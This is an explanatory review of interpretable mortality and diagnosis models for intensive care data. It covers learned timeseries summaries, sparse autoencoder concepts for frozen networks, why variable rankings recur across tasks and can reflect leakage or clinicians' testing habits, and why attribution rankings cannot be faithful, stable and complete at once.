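A day's highest and lowest values don't show whether a patient is improving. In *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data*, Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) keep some information about timing by using a logistic regression with features that resemble a doctor's descriptions, such as a falling blood pressure or hours spent with low oxygen. The Harvard team used the first 24 hours of data on 11,035 MIMIC-III patients to predict death in hospital.

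For each of 28 vital signs and blood tests, the model calculates about a dozen summaries. They include the average, the slope, the number of measurements, and the share of time above or below a threshold. Training chooses the thresholds and also how far back each summary should look. A strict cut-off in time would give the computer no gradient to follow, so the researchers replaced it with a steep but smooth curve. At hour *t*, a measurement has the weight

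w_t = σ((t − 24 + C) / 0.1),

where C is the length of the window in hours. With C = 8.5, hour 15 has a weight of 0.007 and hour 16 a weight of 0.993. The window therefore has an almost sharp edge, but training can still move it. The share of time above a threshold φ uses the same device:

Σ_t w_t m_t σ((x_t − φ) / 0.1) / Σ_t w_t m_t,

where x_t is the value and m_t is the missingness mask, which ensures that only real measurements count.

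With the latest values and the patient's fixed characteristics, this gives 401 features. To reduce this number, Johnson and colleagues penalise the weights with a horseshoe prior, which assumes that most weights are very close to zero but a few may be large. The horseshoe pulls small weights strongly towards zero but, unlike LASSO, leaves large ones almost unchanged.

These are some of the features with the largest coefficients. A positive coefficient raises the predicted risk.

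| Feature | Hours | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Age | – | 14.9 |
| Blood urea nitrogen, latest value | 24 | 6.2 |
| Coma score, average | 5–24 | −5.59 |
| Haematocrit, times measured | 2–24 | −3.81 |
| Coma score, time below 6.08 | 7–24 | 3.37 |
| Creatinine, time below 0.35 mg/dL | 5–24 | 2.76 |
| Inspired oxygen, time above 62.96% | 16–24 | 2.59 |
| Oxygen saturation, time below 92.36% | 10–24 | 2.04 |

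The list shows whether each feature raises or lowers the predicted risk, which the TimeNet relevance scores don't show, and it separates measured values from the staff's decisions to measure. A reader can see that frequent haematocrit tests lower the predicted risk and ask whether another hospital orders them in the same way. The list also links very low creatinine to higher risk. High creatinine is the usual sign of kidney trouble, so this link may reflect patients with little muscle.

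Features that are easy to understand individually can still be hard to interpret together. The coma score appears in four of the top features (its average, its latest value, its time below 6.08 and how often staff measured it). If a patient loses consciousness, at least three of these change at once, so no single coefficient gives the effect of consciousness. In some cases, the window lengths also varied with the random starting values used in training. The researchers call their features interpretable but did not test them with clinicians, and they list a user study as future work.

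### The cost of readability in accuracy

Johnson and colleagues' readable model reached an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.867 for an ordinary logistic regression on the hourly data and 0.900 for an LSTM. The LSTM's lead of 0.013 over the readable model is smaller than its standard error of 0.022 over five splits of the data, so the experiment shows neither that the LSTM is better nor that the two models are equally good.

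Zhu and colleagues describe their scorecards as on par with black-box models, although random forests had the highest AUROC in both of their comparisons. The scorecards used at most 82 parameters, while a random forest used about a million. Adding variables brought diminishing returns. On eICU, going from 10 to 15 variables raised AUROC by 0.015, and going from 15 to 40 raised it by only 0.005.

Some of the accuracy that developers attribute to complexity may instead come from careful fitting. AutoScore, an older method for making scorecards, rescales the weights of a logistic regression and rounds them to the nearest whole number. Its scorecards were substantially worse than GroupFasterRisk's with the same number of variables, and some had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning that higher scores tended to go with lower risk. A developer who had tried only AutoScore would have concluded that making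 a model readable greatly reduces its accuracy.

Sparsity seems to reduce predictive performance only slightly for mortality. The loss may be larger for diagnoses, judging by the gap between the ten-term formulas and the TimeNet classifiers on the phenotype tasks. One possible reason is that the worst values of the first day capture how ill a patient is overall, which matters a great deal for survival but less for telling one disease from another. Both mortality studies made a single prediction from the first day's data, so their results may not apply to models that update a prediction every hour.

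### Concepts inside a frozen network

Some hospitals may already have a deep network that they don't want to replace. A sparse autoencoder can help describe what such a network represents without changing it. The network's hidden numbers are hard to interpret directly because each one mixes several medical signals, as HealthNet's units do. *Glyph*, a system for clinical models trained on images, reports and laboratory data, uses sparse autoencoders for this reason.

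Suppose a network's hidden state has only two numbers, and the network encodes kidney failure as (1, 1), shock as (1, −1) and fever as (0, 1). The first number rises with both kidney failure and shock, so it has no single meaning. A patient with the hidden state (2, 2) could have kidney failure at strength 2, or shock at strength 2 together with fever at strength 4. A sparse autoencoder is trained to use few concepts, so it favors the first description.

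In general, the autoencoder learns a dictionary with more concepts than the network has hidden numbers. It calculates a strength z_k for every concept, keeps only the K largest and rebuilds the hidden state as

x̂ = Σ_k z_k p_k + b,

where p_k is the direction of concept *k* and b is a constant. Training minimises the difference between x̂ and the real hidden state. *Glyph* (2026) notes that the standard version tends to split broad concepts into many narrow ones. Its remedy is to order the dictionary so that the first entries have to encode broad concepts and later ones add finer distinctions.

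Yeo and colleagues designed the Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder (TI-SAE) for intensive care records, where a useful concept should be tied to a specific time and a few variables. They applied it to 48-hour records with about 135 variables from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, using frozen networks that predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than seven days.

The frozen network produces a list of hidden numbers for every observation, such as the creatinine at hour 20. TI-SAE arranges these lists in a grid of hours and variables and describes the grid with a dictionary of 1,280 concepts. The strength of concept *k* at hour *t* is

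A_kt = max(0, Σ_v W_kv (h_tv · d_k) + b_k),

where the sum covers the variables measured in that hour, h_tv is the hidden list for variable *v*, and d_k is the direction that the concept detects. At most five of the weights W_kv are nonzero, and only the three largest take part in rebuilding the grid. A further penalty encourages each concept to use variables from one organ system.

Each concept can have up to four time windows, which the researchers call islands. A window with centre μ and width s multiplies the concept's strength by

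exp(−(t − μ)² / (2s²)).

With a centre at hour 24 and a width of 3 hours, the factor is 1 at hour 24, 0.61 at hour 27 and 0.01 at hour 33. TI-SAE calculates the centres and widths separately for each patient, so the same concept can describe early kidney failure in one patient and late kidney failure in another. It keeps 128 of the 5,120 possible windows per patient.

The dictionary describes what the network represents, which is not necessarily what affects the prediction. Yeo and colleagues therefore train a second, small network, the selector, to pick 64 windows per patient. It minimises

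(z_keep − z)² + 0.1 × max(0, 0.5 − c(z_full − z_drop)).

Here z is the original network's output before it is converted to a probability. The output is z_keep when the rebuilt grid contains only the selected windows, z_full when it contains all windows, and z_drop when it contains everything except the selected windows. The value of c is 1 or −1, depending on the predicted class. The selected windows should reproduce the prediction, and removing them should weaken it.

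For one patient, a kidney concept was active around hour 20, another with falling urine output around hour 33, and a coma concept around hour 46. An hourly attribution grid would contain scores for the same measurements, but the reader would have to work out this short history from them.

### Results on five architectures

Yeo and colleagues compared TI-SAE with other explanation methods by AOPC, the average drop in the predicted class's probability as they alter the top-ranked observations. In their main test, they replace each of these observations with the patient's value for the same variable that is nearest in time. They also tried deleting observations and inserting the median. Each cell of the table gives TI-SAE's AOPC followed by that of the best competing method.

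| Network | Nearest value | Deletion | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with binned values | 0.086, 0.063 | 0.197, 0.191 | 0.092, 0.100 |
| The same, pre-trained | 0.076, 0.054 | 0.071, 0.069 | 0.071, 0.086 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097, 0.062 | 0.118, 0.143 | 0.099, 0.098 |
| BAT | 0.043, 0.037 | 0.074, 0.100 | 0.038, 0.071 |
| STraTS | 0.016, 0.071 | 0.067, 0.252 | 0.015, 0.106 |

TI-SAE has the highest AOPC on four of the five networks in the main test, which replaces readings with the nearest value. It leads on only two networks when readings are deleted and one when they are replaced with the median. The researchers prefer the nearest value because it keeps the record realistic. However, this choice may also favour methods that highlight whole stretches of a variable, since replacing a single reading with its neighbour usually changes little. The median test favours Integrated Gradients,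 which uses the same median values as its baseline.

TI-SAE fails on STraTS because each layer of this network averages its input with its newly calculated values, which makes the hidden lists of different observations more and more alike. TI-SAE can only assign observations to concepts if these lists stay distinct. When Yeo and colleagues replaced the averaging with a more common design, AOPC for mortality in MIMIC-III rose from 0.015 to 0.044, still slightly below the 0.048 of Integrated Gradients. The original STraTS was the most accurate of the five networks on that task, with an AUROC of 0.873 against 0.858 to 0.861 for the others. A hospital that chose its network to suit TI-SAE would therefore give up some accuracy, so translating a black box into concepts doesn't completely avoid the trade-off between accuracy and readability.

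The dictionary, trained on MIMIC-III, also worked without retraining on MIMIC-IV patients from 2014 onwards. TI-SAE's AOPC for mortality fell from 0.149 to 0.130, while that of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045. However, both sets of patients came from the same hospital, and 440 of the 1,280 concepts never appeared in the later group.

### Reproducible concepts, less reproducible credit

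A concept is a poor basis for an explanation if it disappears when the dictionary is retrained. Yeo and colleagues trained the whole system three times with different random starting values and matched similar concepts between runs. The variable weights of matched concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.72, where 1 means identical proportions and random matching gives 0.03. In 77% of the pairs, at least two of the three main variables were the same, compared with 1.2% by chance.

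Agreement about individual patients was weaker. The correlation between the strengths of matched concepts across patients was 0.41, and the score for how well one run's ranking recovered another run's 64 most important concepts was 0.40 (0.07 by chance). Most of this variation seems to come from the dictionary. When the researchers kept one dictionary and retrained only the selector, two runs shared about 53 of the 64 selected concepts for an average patient. A hospital can therefore expect fairly consistent explanations if it keeps the same dictionary, but if it retrains everything, the new model may use familiar concepts to explain predictions for different patients than before.

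Different networks also produced similar variable groups. Between 77% and 88% of matched concepts shared at least two of their three main variables with the first transformer's dictionary, while agreement on which concepts mattered was much closer to chance. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the groups come largely from the data. A concept that combines creatinine, urea and urine output is weak evidence about how a particular network works, because almost any network trained on these records would produce a similar one. The timing and the selection provide the evidence about the network, but they are less reproducible.

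### What the concept labels contribute

The concepts have no names, so a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a label and description for each one from its three main variables, its association with death and up to 20 example records. Four clinicians with at least ten years' experience then rated 30 labels from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). Each clinician's average rating was between 4.07 and 4.40, and none gave a 1.

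The ratings show that the labels usually fit the examples, but not that the network uses the concepts as the labels suggest. Some labels also went beyond what the variables could support. Clinicians objected to names such as "cardiogenic shock" where the three variables could not distinguish between kinds of shock. A concept labelled as sustained normal temperature depended almost entirely on temperature because the other two variables were so rarely measured. A concept for severe acidosis included a type of insulin, perhaps only because many of those patients had diabetes.

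The researchers also tested whether the concepts improve written explanations. A language model wrote two short texts about each of 50 patients, one based on TI-SAE's five main concepts and the other on the 75 observations that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. For identifying clinical concepts, a majority of the four clinicians preferred the TI-SAE text for 39 patients and the Integrated Gradients text for four, with seven ties. For faithfulness to the analysis behind each text, a majority preferred each version for four patients, with 42 ties.

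The labels account for much of this advantage. A second language model, acting as judge, preferred the TI-SAE texts by 33 to 15 on clinical concepts, but the result was 24 to 23 when Yeo and colleagues removed the labels and descriptions and kept the variables, weights and time windows. They caution that without labels the concepts no longer clearly beat scores for individual observations. When a language model first grouped the observations from Integrated Gradients into concepts for each patient, those texts won by 39 to 11. Part of what readers liked was evidently the medical wording, which a language model can supply for almost any explanation. The labels still have a firmer basis than a separate summary for each patient, because they draw on many patients in whom the same concept was active.

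### Short explanations and faithful ones

A short scorecard is faithful because it contains the whole calculation, but a short list of concepts leaves some of the calculation out, so its faithfulness depends on how the developer shortened it. Yeo and colleagues tested this by removing one constraint at a time from the TI-SAE for the first transformer, using MIMIC-III mortality. Removing the limit on variables per concept reduced AOPC from 0.149 to 0.061, so in this case the shorter variable lists were also more faithful. Removing the time windows barely changed AOPC (0.145), but the concepts no longer showed when something had happened.

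Removing the preference for a single organ system raised AOPC to 0.184, but the share of concepts with at least two variables from the same system fell from 92% to 37%. One concept combined albumin, saline and magnesium sulphate, which clinicians would not recognise as a condition. The network apparently mixes organ systems more than doctors do, and forcing its concepts into familiar categories made the explanation more plausible but less faithful.

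The high AOPC needs to be interpreted with some care because the selector, unlike Integrated Gradients, is trained on an objective that resembles the test. But the objective alone doesn't explain the result, since a selector trained with the same objective on the raw hidden numbers, without a dictionary, reached an AOPC of only 0.038.

An explanation can also contain enough to reproduce a prediction but not everything the prediction depends on. For the same model, keeping the top 10% of observations and replacing the rest with nearby values changed the predicted probability by only −0.004 on average, though increases and decreases may have cancelled out. Altering the top 10% and keeping the rest lowered the probability by only 0.082, because intensive care records contain so much overlapping information that the remaining 90% could largely make up for the change. Predictions also kept shifting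 as the researchers removed more of the 64 selected concepts, well beyond the first five, so a clinician who reads that five concepts drove a prediction may overestimate how much it depends on them.

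## Which variables the explanations highlight from task to task

Published rankings of variables are similar across prediction tasks. Age, consciousness, blood pressure, lactate and kidney function often rank near the top, whether the model predicts death, sepsis or kidney injury. Part of the overlap is medical, since a very ill patient is at risk of many things at once. The rest comes from how hospitals define diagnoses, start treatments and order tests, and a ranking doesn't separate these causes.

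### Rankings by task

The table below compares rankings from 2025 and 2026. For mortality, it covers trauma patients studied by Millarch and colleagues, stroke patients in *Advanced predictive modeling for enhanced mortality prediction in ICU stroke patients* (2025), patients with atrial fibrillation in *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), and cancer patients in *Improving mortality prediction in critically ill cancer patients* (2026). For sepsis, it covers *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues, 2026), which compared several networks on the records of 40,336 patients.

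Four of the studies predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Three concern patients with sepsis: *Prediction of Moderate-to-Severe Sepsis-Associated Acute Kidney Injury* (2025), *Stage prediction of acute kidney injury in sepsis patients* (2025) and *Machine learning model for predicting the risk of AKI* (2026). The fourth is *Comparative machine learning to predict acute kidney injury in traumatic brain injury* (2026). *Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs* (Cifci, Öney and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to predict six outcomes. All the studies used SHAP, but the order in the two cancer rows comes from the importance scores of CatBoost, a boosted-tree method.

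| Prediction | Patients, data and model | Leading variables |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | Trauma, Danish hospitals, transformer | Age, earlier illnesses, paramedics' rating of consciousness |
| Death | Stroke, neural network | Eye, verbal and motor scores of the coma scale |
| Death in the ICU | Atrial fibrillation, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV | Urine output, oxygen saturation, urea, anion gap |
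| Death in the ICU | Cancer, boosted trees | Ventilation, therapeutic objectives, methylene blue, vasopressors |
| 30-day survival | Cancer, boosted trees | SAPS III severity score, bilirubin, body mass index |
| Sepsis up to 6 hours ahead | PhysioNet 2019 data, several networks | Mean blood pressure, lactate, heart rate, oxygen saturation, white cells, glucose |
| Kidney injury, 48 hours | Sepsis | Urine output, ventilation, kidney-damaging drugs, SOFA organ failure score |
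| Kidney injury by stage | Sepsis, random forest | Urine output, body mass index, SOFA, urea |
| Kidney injury | Sepsis, MIMIC-IV, boosted trees | Creatinine, urea |
| Kidney injury | Brain trauma, MIMIC-IV, boosted trees | Urine output, ventilation, weight, age |
| Six outcomes together | eICU, graph network | Age, sodium trend, creatinine trend, vasopressors |

The coma scale ranks first for stroke deaths, and it was also the top variable in *Transformer-based model for predicting length of stay in intensive care unit* (2025), which covers patients with sepsis. Lactate appears again, lower in the ranking, for deaths from trauma and cancer, as does systolic pressure for kidney injury after brain trauma. These variables describe how ill a patient is overall, so a high rank for any of them gives little evidence about which disease a model detects. A variable may be absent only because the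 researchers did not have it, and the sepsis data, for example, contain no coma score.

Few variables rank high for only one diagnosis. Kidney-damaging drugs are an exception, ranking high only for kidney injury. In the TimeNet classifiers, glucose ranks first for diabetes with complications, and systolic pressure ranks first for hypertension. But glucose is also a leading variable for sepsis, and average glucose is among the top three for death in *Construction and validation of a 28-day mortality prediction model for refeeding syndrome* (2026), a study of a metabolic disorder that can occur when malnourished patients are fed again. Glucose's first place therefore distinguishes the diabetes ranking better than its mere presence among the leading variables.

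For respiratory failure, Cifci and colleagues describe rising temperature, falling oxygen saturation and more variable breathing, but they report the same pattern for sepsis. Their paper is also inconsistent, since the abstract names lactate among the dominant variables while the results section puts age and sodium first. In *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning* (2026), a study of children in the operating theatre, oxygen saturation, inspired oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide influenced predictions more than the ventilator's pressure and volume settings did.

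Oxygen measures can also rank last in patients with failing lungs, as they did in *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting mortality risk* (2025), which predicted death in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS). Poor oxygenation is part of the definition of ARDS, so all these patients have it, and it probably distinguishes survivors from non-survivors less well. The study also used three overlapping oxygen measures, which may have lowered each one's relevance score.

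### Eight forecasts from one network

The rankings in the table come from different patients, inputs and models as well as different tasks. *OmniTFT* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these differences by training a single network to forecast eight quantities: blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, oxygen saturation, creatinine, lactate, and the ratio of oxygen saturation to inspired oxygen. The targets share most of the network, but each has its own output layer. The training data came from MIMIC-IV patients with sepsis, ARDS or kidney injury.

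Xu and colleagues ranked the inputs by SHAP and by the weights that OmniTFT uses to select variables. The leading input's share of the selection weight was 44% for the blood pressure target, 32% for heart rate, 29% for temperature and 22–25% for the other five targets. Creatine kinase, ferritin and lactate dehydrogenase, which are blood markers of muscle damage, iron storage and tissue damage, recurred across several targets. Hospitals don't measure these markers every hour. If a patient has no result, OmniTFT receives the median value, so any other value also shows that the patient was tested. The three markers may therefore recur partly because doctors test sicker patients more widely.

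The published heatmap of selection weights probably makes the targets look more alike than they are. Xu and colleagues took the top 15 inputs for each target and showed the 20 that appeared on the most lists, which tends to leave out inputs that matter for only one target. Cells for inputs outside a target's top 15 have the lowest colour, and the researchers warn against reading this as zero.

### Comparing scores across tasks

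Xu and colleagues also warn against comparing the size of attributions across targets, because each target has its own scale. Attributions for a blood pressure forecast are in millimetres of mercury, while those for a creatinine forecast are in milligrams per decilitre. The table illustrates the problem using invented average attributions for two forecasts.

| Input | Blood pressure forecast (mmHg) | Share | Creatinine forecast (mg/dL) | Share |
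|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure | 3.0 | 60% | 0.02 | 10% |
| Heart rate | 1.0 | 20% | 0.01 | 5% |
| Lactate | 0.6 | 12% | 0.03 | 15% |
| Creatinine | 0.4 | 8% | 0.14 | 70% |

Going by the raw numbers, past creatinine matters more for forecasting blood pressure (0.4) than for forecasting creatinine (0.14). If a hospital reports creatinine in micromoles per litre, the 0.14 becomes 12.4 and the conclusion reverses, although the model is the same. Shares avoid this problem. The share of input *j* is

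s_j = G_j / (G_1 + G_2 + … + G_M),

where G_j is its average absolute attribution and M is the number of inputs. Changing the unit multiplies every term by the same number, which cancels out.

Attributions from different models aren't directly comparable, even when the models all predict probabilities. Suppose that a high lactate doubles a patient's odds of each of two complications, one with a 2% risk and the other with a 30% risk. The first risk rises by about 2 percentage points and the second by about 16. Lactate therefore looks about eight times as important for the more common complication when attributions are in percentage points, but equally important for both when they are in log-odds.

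Ranks are also unaffected by units. In the invented example, the rank correlation between the two forecasts is −0.8, so the inputs are in nearly opposite order. But ranks don't show how far apart the inputs are, so shares of 60% and 20% give the same order as shares of 26% and 25%.

A third option is to compare the top *k* inputs for each task, usually with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one. Two top-ten lists with eight inputs in common have an index of 8/12, or 0.67. The overlap expected by chance depends on the number of candidate inputs. Two random top-ten lists would share about six inputs if drawn from the benchmark's 17 variables, but fewer than one if drawn from OmniTFT's 140.

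The overlap between tasks needs to be compared with the variation within one task. When Xu and colleagues resampled the patients and kept the model fixed, the top-ten overlap for a single target was between 0.67 and 0.82, which means eight or nine shared inputs. Two tasks that share eight of their top ten inputs may therefore differ no more than two patient samples do for the same task, and retraining the model can add variation.

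Comparing variables' shares of importance between two tasks requires the same candidate inputs for both and a clear denominator. If OmniTFT's percentages cover only the five leading inputs, an even split would give each 20%, so a top input with 22% would barely stand out, but 22% would be substantial as a share of all the inputs.

### High ranks that don't indicate disease

A variable may rank high because it helped to define the label. Under the KDIGO guideline, a patient has kidney injury if creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or reaches 1.5 times its baseline. Low urine output per kilogram of body weight also counts. Urine output ranks first in three of the four kidney studies in the table, and creatinine ranks first in the fourth. If the researchers applied the urine criterion, the definition may also explain why weight and body mass index rank so high. The rankings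 largely repeat the definition and are weak evidence about what causes kidney injury. The models can still be useful, because a patient close to the threshold needs attention.

The problem is worse if an input contains information from after the event, which researchers call label leakage. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, predicted deaths in MIMIC-IV from diagnosis codes alone. Hospitals finalise these codes after discharge, so doctors could not use them during the stay. A logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, and its leading variables included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. They also reviewed 92 published models that predicted an outcome of the same hospital stay, and 37 used such codes as inputs. The cancer study may have a similar fault, because it ranks length of ICU stay fifth for death in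 the ICU, and nobody knows the full length of a stay until the patient has left or died.

Treatments rank high because doctors give them to the sickest patients. Ventilation, methylene blue (a rescue drug for shock) and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) are among the top four variables for predicting whether cancer patients die in the ICU. In the same study, patients' condition before intensive care mattered more than their treatment there for predicting 30-day survival. In the trauma model, opioids had an importance of 0.056 per measurement at 12 hours, compared with 0.029 for the coma scale, but this does not show that opioids cause trauma patients' deaths. A model that relies on treatments partly reflects a judgement the staff have already made. It can also mislead them, because stopping a vasopressor may lower the predicted risk while the patient gets worse.

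Tests can rank high because doctors order them when worried about a patient. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured this effect in 669,452 patients of two Boston hospitals, most of them outside intensive care. They predicted whether patients would be alive three years later, using either a test's result or its timing (the hour, the weekday and the interval since the previous test). Timing was more accurate than the result for 118 of the 174 tests that improved on a prediction from age, sex and race.

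Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those whose count was abnormally low at 4 pm and 91.4% of those whose count was abnormally high at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order this test at 4 am unless a patient is ill. Inpatients account for many of the early tests, but Agniel and colleagues found that the clinical setting explained only part of the difference in survival.

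More than 40% of the lactate values are missing in Cifci and colleagues' intensive care data, because staff usually order the test only if they suspect organ failure. The researchers fill the gaps with smoothed estimates, so a sudden jump in the series may still indicate that someone ordered a test.

Researchers can test for this effect by counting only the predictions made before staff act. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), excluding predictions made after the first lactate order lowered AUROC to 0.75 under one definition, but excluding those made after orders for blood cultures and antibiotics did not lower it. The effect can also be small. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested a model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. Its AUROC at four sites was 0.82–0.92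 overall and 0.80–0.90 when measured against the clinicians' own first orders. The previous version was much less useful in two emergency departments, where the median warning time was 0 minutes (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024).

A variable can also stand in for a correlated one. Creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail, and they were the top two variables in the MIMIC-IV model of kidney injury in sepsis. When the same model was applied to patients from elsewhere, creatinine stayed first, but bilirubin took second place and urea had little influence. Kidney function may have mattered just as much in those patients, since creatinine carries much of the same information as urea.

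Severity scores also make variable rankings harder to interpret because they combine many measurements. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) predicts kidney injury after heart surgery and ranks the APS III severity score third and creatinine fourth. APS III already includes creatinine, so creatinine's own rank understates its influence.

### The argument from familiar rankings

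Researchers often treat a clinically familiar ranking of variables as evidence that a model works. Taparugssanagorn and colleagues note that their top variables are recognised signs of sepsis and infer that the models rely at least partly on plausible physiology. The atrial fibrillation study similarly argues that its clinically coherent patterns support the models' "face validity".

A familiar ranking makes some faults less likely. If a programmer had swapped two columns, or if the model depended mainly on bed numbers or priests' visits, something odd would probably appear near the top. But checking the ranking is much better for finding faults than for ruling them out. Suppose that 95% of sound models and 80% of flawed ones produce a familiar ranking, and that a model is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A familiar ranking then raises the chance that the model is sound from 50% to only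 54%, while an unfamiliar one lowers it to 20%.

Flawed models easily pass clinicians' plausibility checks, partly because researchers choose inputs that doctors already consider relevant. The sepsis data have 40 input variables. If clinicians would accept 30 of them as plausible signs of sepsis, a top five picked at random would contain only plausible variables 22% of the time.

Leakage can make a ranking look even more convincing. Cardiac arrest, brain death and bleeding in the brain are all sensible predictors of death, so Ramadan and colleagues' model would pass a check for clinical plausibility despite being useless at the bedside. Cifci and colleagues deliberately trained a version of their network on data from after each outcome, and its AUROC rose above 0.98. They recognised the fault from this implausibly high value, a check that doesn't depend on the ranking.

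A model can also give a familiar variable the wrong effect. In Zhu and colleagues' unconstrained scorecards, a coma score of 3 counted as safer than a score of 6. A doctor would not see this from a ranking of the variables, even if the coma score ranked first.

A familiar ranking of variables does not show that a model is accurate enough to use. The best single network in the sepsis study detected 75% of the cases, but its F1-score of 0.454 implies that only about a third of its alarms were correct. Five network types ranked mostly the same variables highly, which Taparugssanagorn and colleagues take as support for the explanations. But all five learned from the same records and labels, so they could share the same fault.

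The argument is weaker still if researchers also accept surprising results. Cifci and colleagues say the importance of age and creatinine agrees with medical knowledge, and they present a combination of low sodium and rising creatinine as a new risk pattern. The ARDS study calls the low rank of its oxygen measures surprising, then explains it with earlier evidence that oxygenation does not reliably predict death. Either explanation may be right, but a ranking cannot validate a model if researchers would accept any ranking.

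Removing inputs tests more directly which ones a model needs. Xu and colleagues removed heart rate, oxygen saturation and temperature from a fixed breathing-rate model, which changed 45% of its clinical input slots. The average error went from 3.08 to 3.04 breaths per minute, a difference well within the uncertainty. The patient's earlier breathing rates, which the model still had, were apparently enough. A ranking with heart rate near the top would have looked sensible to doctors, even though the model could forecast about as well without it.

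## Whether retraining or another method gives the same ranking

Intensive care measurements overlap so much that a model can often do without some of them, as Xu and colleagues' breathing-rate model did. Two models trained on the same records can therefore be equally accurate but rely on different variables, and their rankings will differ even if both explanations are faithful. A developer can check for this by retraining with a new random seed, which changes a network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the patients. The developer can also resample the patients or try another explanation method.

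### How closely two rankings agree

Spearman's correlation measures how far variables move between two rankings. If variable *j* moves by d_j places in a list of *n*, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_j d_j² / [n(n² − 1)].

Kendall's correlation counts pairs of variables. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2].

Both equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The Jaccard index of the top *k* ignores everything below place *k*.

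Suppose retraining a model on the benchmark's 17 variables swaps the top three in the ranking with the next three and leaves the other 11 in place.

| Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.93 |
| Kendall | 0.87 |
| Kendall, weighted towards the top | 0.73 |
| Jaccard, top three | 0 |

A developer who reports only the Spearman correlation would call this ranking stable, but a clinician who looks at the top three variables would see a completely different explanation. With 76 inputs, the same exchange gives a Spearman correlation of 0.999. The weighted version in the table comes from *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues, 2022), which uses it to compare lists of patients. First place has a weight of 1, second place 1/2 and third place 1/3, and each pair counts in proportion to the sum of its two weights.

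Conversely, a model's top features can stay fairly stable while its lower ranks change. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of training runs. A linear model had the highest Spearman correlation, 0.917, while two tree ensembles averaged only 0.76 to 0.79 because their many unimportant features changed places. Yet the tree ensembles had the most stable top fives, with Jaccard indices of 0.80 and 0.76, compared with 0.38 for a neural network.

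The size of the changes in the attributions can be misleading too, because small changes can reorder features whose attributions are close together. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), which ran KernelSHAP repeatedly on a credit dataset, nearly every comparison between runs looked stable when measured by the distance between attributions, but 10–65% failed the test when measured by the overlap of the top three features. For one network, two runs with random sampling ranked different features first 43% of the time.

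None of these measures shows that a ranking is correct. Listing the variables alphabetically would score 1 on all of them.

### Two models of blood pressure

Mean blood pressure is approximately (systolic + 2 × diastolic)/3. If this formula held exactly, these two models would give every patient the same risk score:

Model A: 0.3 × mean

Model B: 0.1 × systolic + 0.2 × diastolic

For a blood pressure of 120/75, the mean is 90 and both scores are 27. The L1 penalty is also the same, because the weights add up to 0.3 in both models. Both models are therefore equally good solutions for LASSO, as is any blend of the two, such as 0.15 × mean + 0.05 × systolic + 0.10 × diastolic. The model the software returns may depend on a detail such as column order. But model A ranks mean pressure first and gives the other two no importance, while model B ranks diastolic pressure first and gives the mean no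 importance.

Standardising the variables breaks the tie. Suppose systolic pressure has a standard deviation of 24 mmHg and diastolic pressure 10 mmHg, with a correlation of 0.7 between them. Mean arterial pressure then has a standard deviation of 13.5 mmHg. A developer who divides each variable by its standard deviation must multiply its weight by the same number to keep the predictions unchanged.

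| Model | Units | Mean | Systolic | Diastolic | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | mmHg | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | mmHg | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| A | standard deviations | 4.06 | 0 | 0 | 4.06 |
| B | standard deviations | 0 | 2.40 | 2.00 | 4.40 |

Model A now has the smaller penalty, so LASSO prefers it. This would be true for any standard deviations, because the standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard deviations, and equals it only if systolic and diastolic pressure are perfectly correlated. The preference for mean pressure therefore comes from the arithmetic and is not evidence that mean pressure matters more medically. Standardisation also reverses the order within model B, where systolic pressure now ranks above diastolic.

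Real records don't follow the formula exactly because staff round values, readings contain errors, and some monitors calculate the mean from the whole pressure wave. If a recorded mean is 2 mmHg too high, the two scores differ by 0.6. Such differences turn an exact tie between the models into a slight preference for one, perhaps only because one column contains less error than another. A different sample of patients or a new type of monitor could reverse that preference, so the ranking remains fragile.

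### Why a ranking can't be faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this problem has no perfect solution, meaning a ranking that is faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one variable above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is larger. It is stable if it is the same for every model the training procedure can produce, and complete if it orders every pair of variables.

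The proof needs one assumption, which the researchers call the Rashomon property: for any two variables in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first has the larger attribution and another in which the second does. Models A and B are an example for mean and systolic pressure. Suppose a ranking were faithful, stable and complete. Completeness requires it to place one of the two variables higher, say the mean, and stability requires the same order for every model. But in model B systolic pressure has the larger attribution, so faithfulness requires the opposite order, which is a contradiction.

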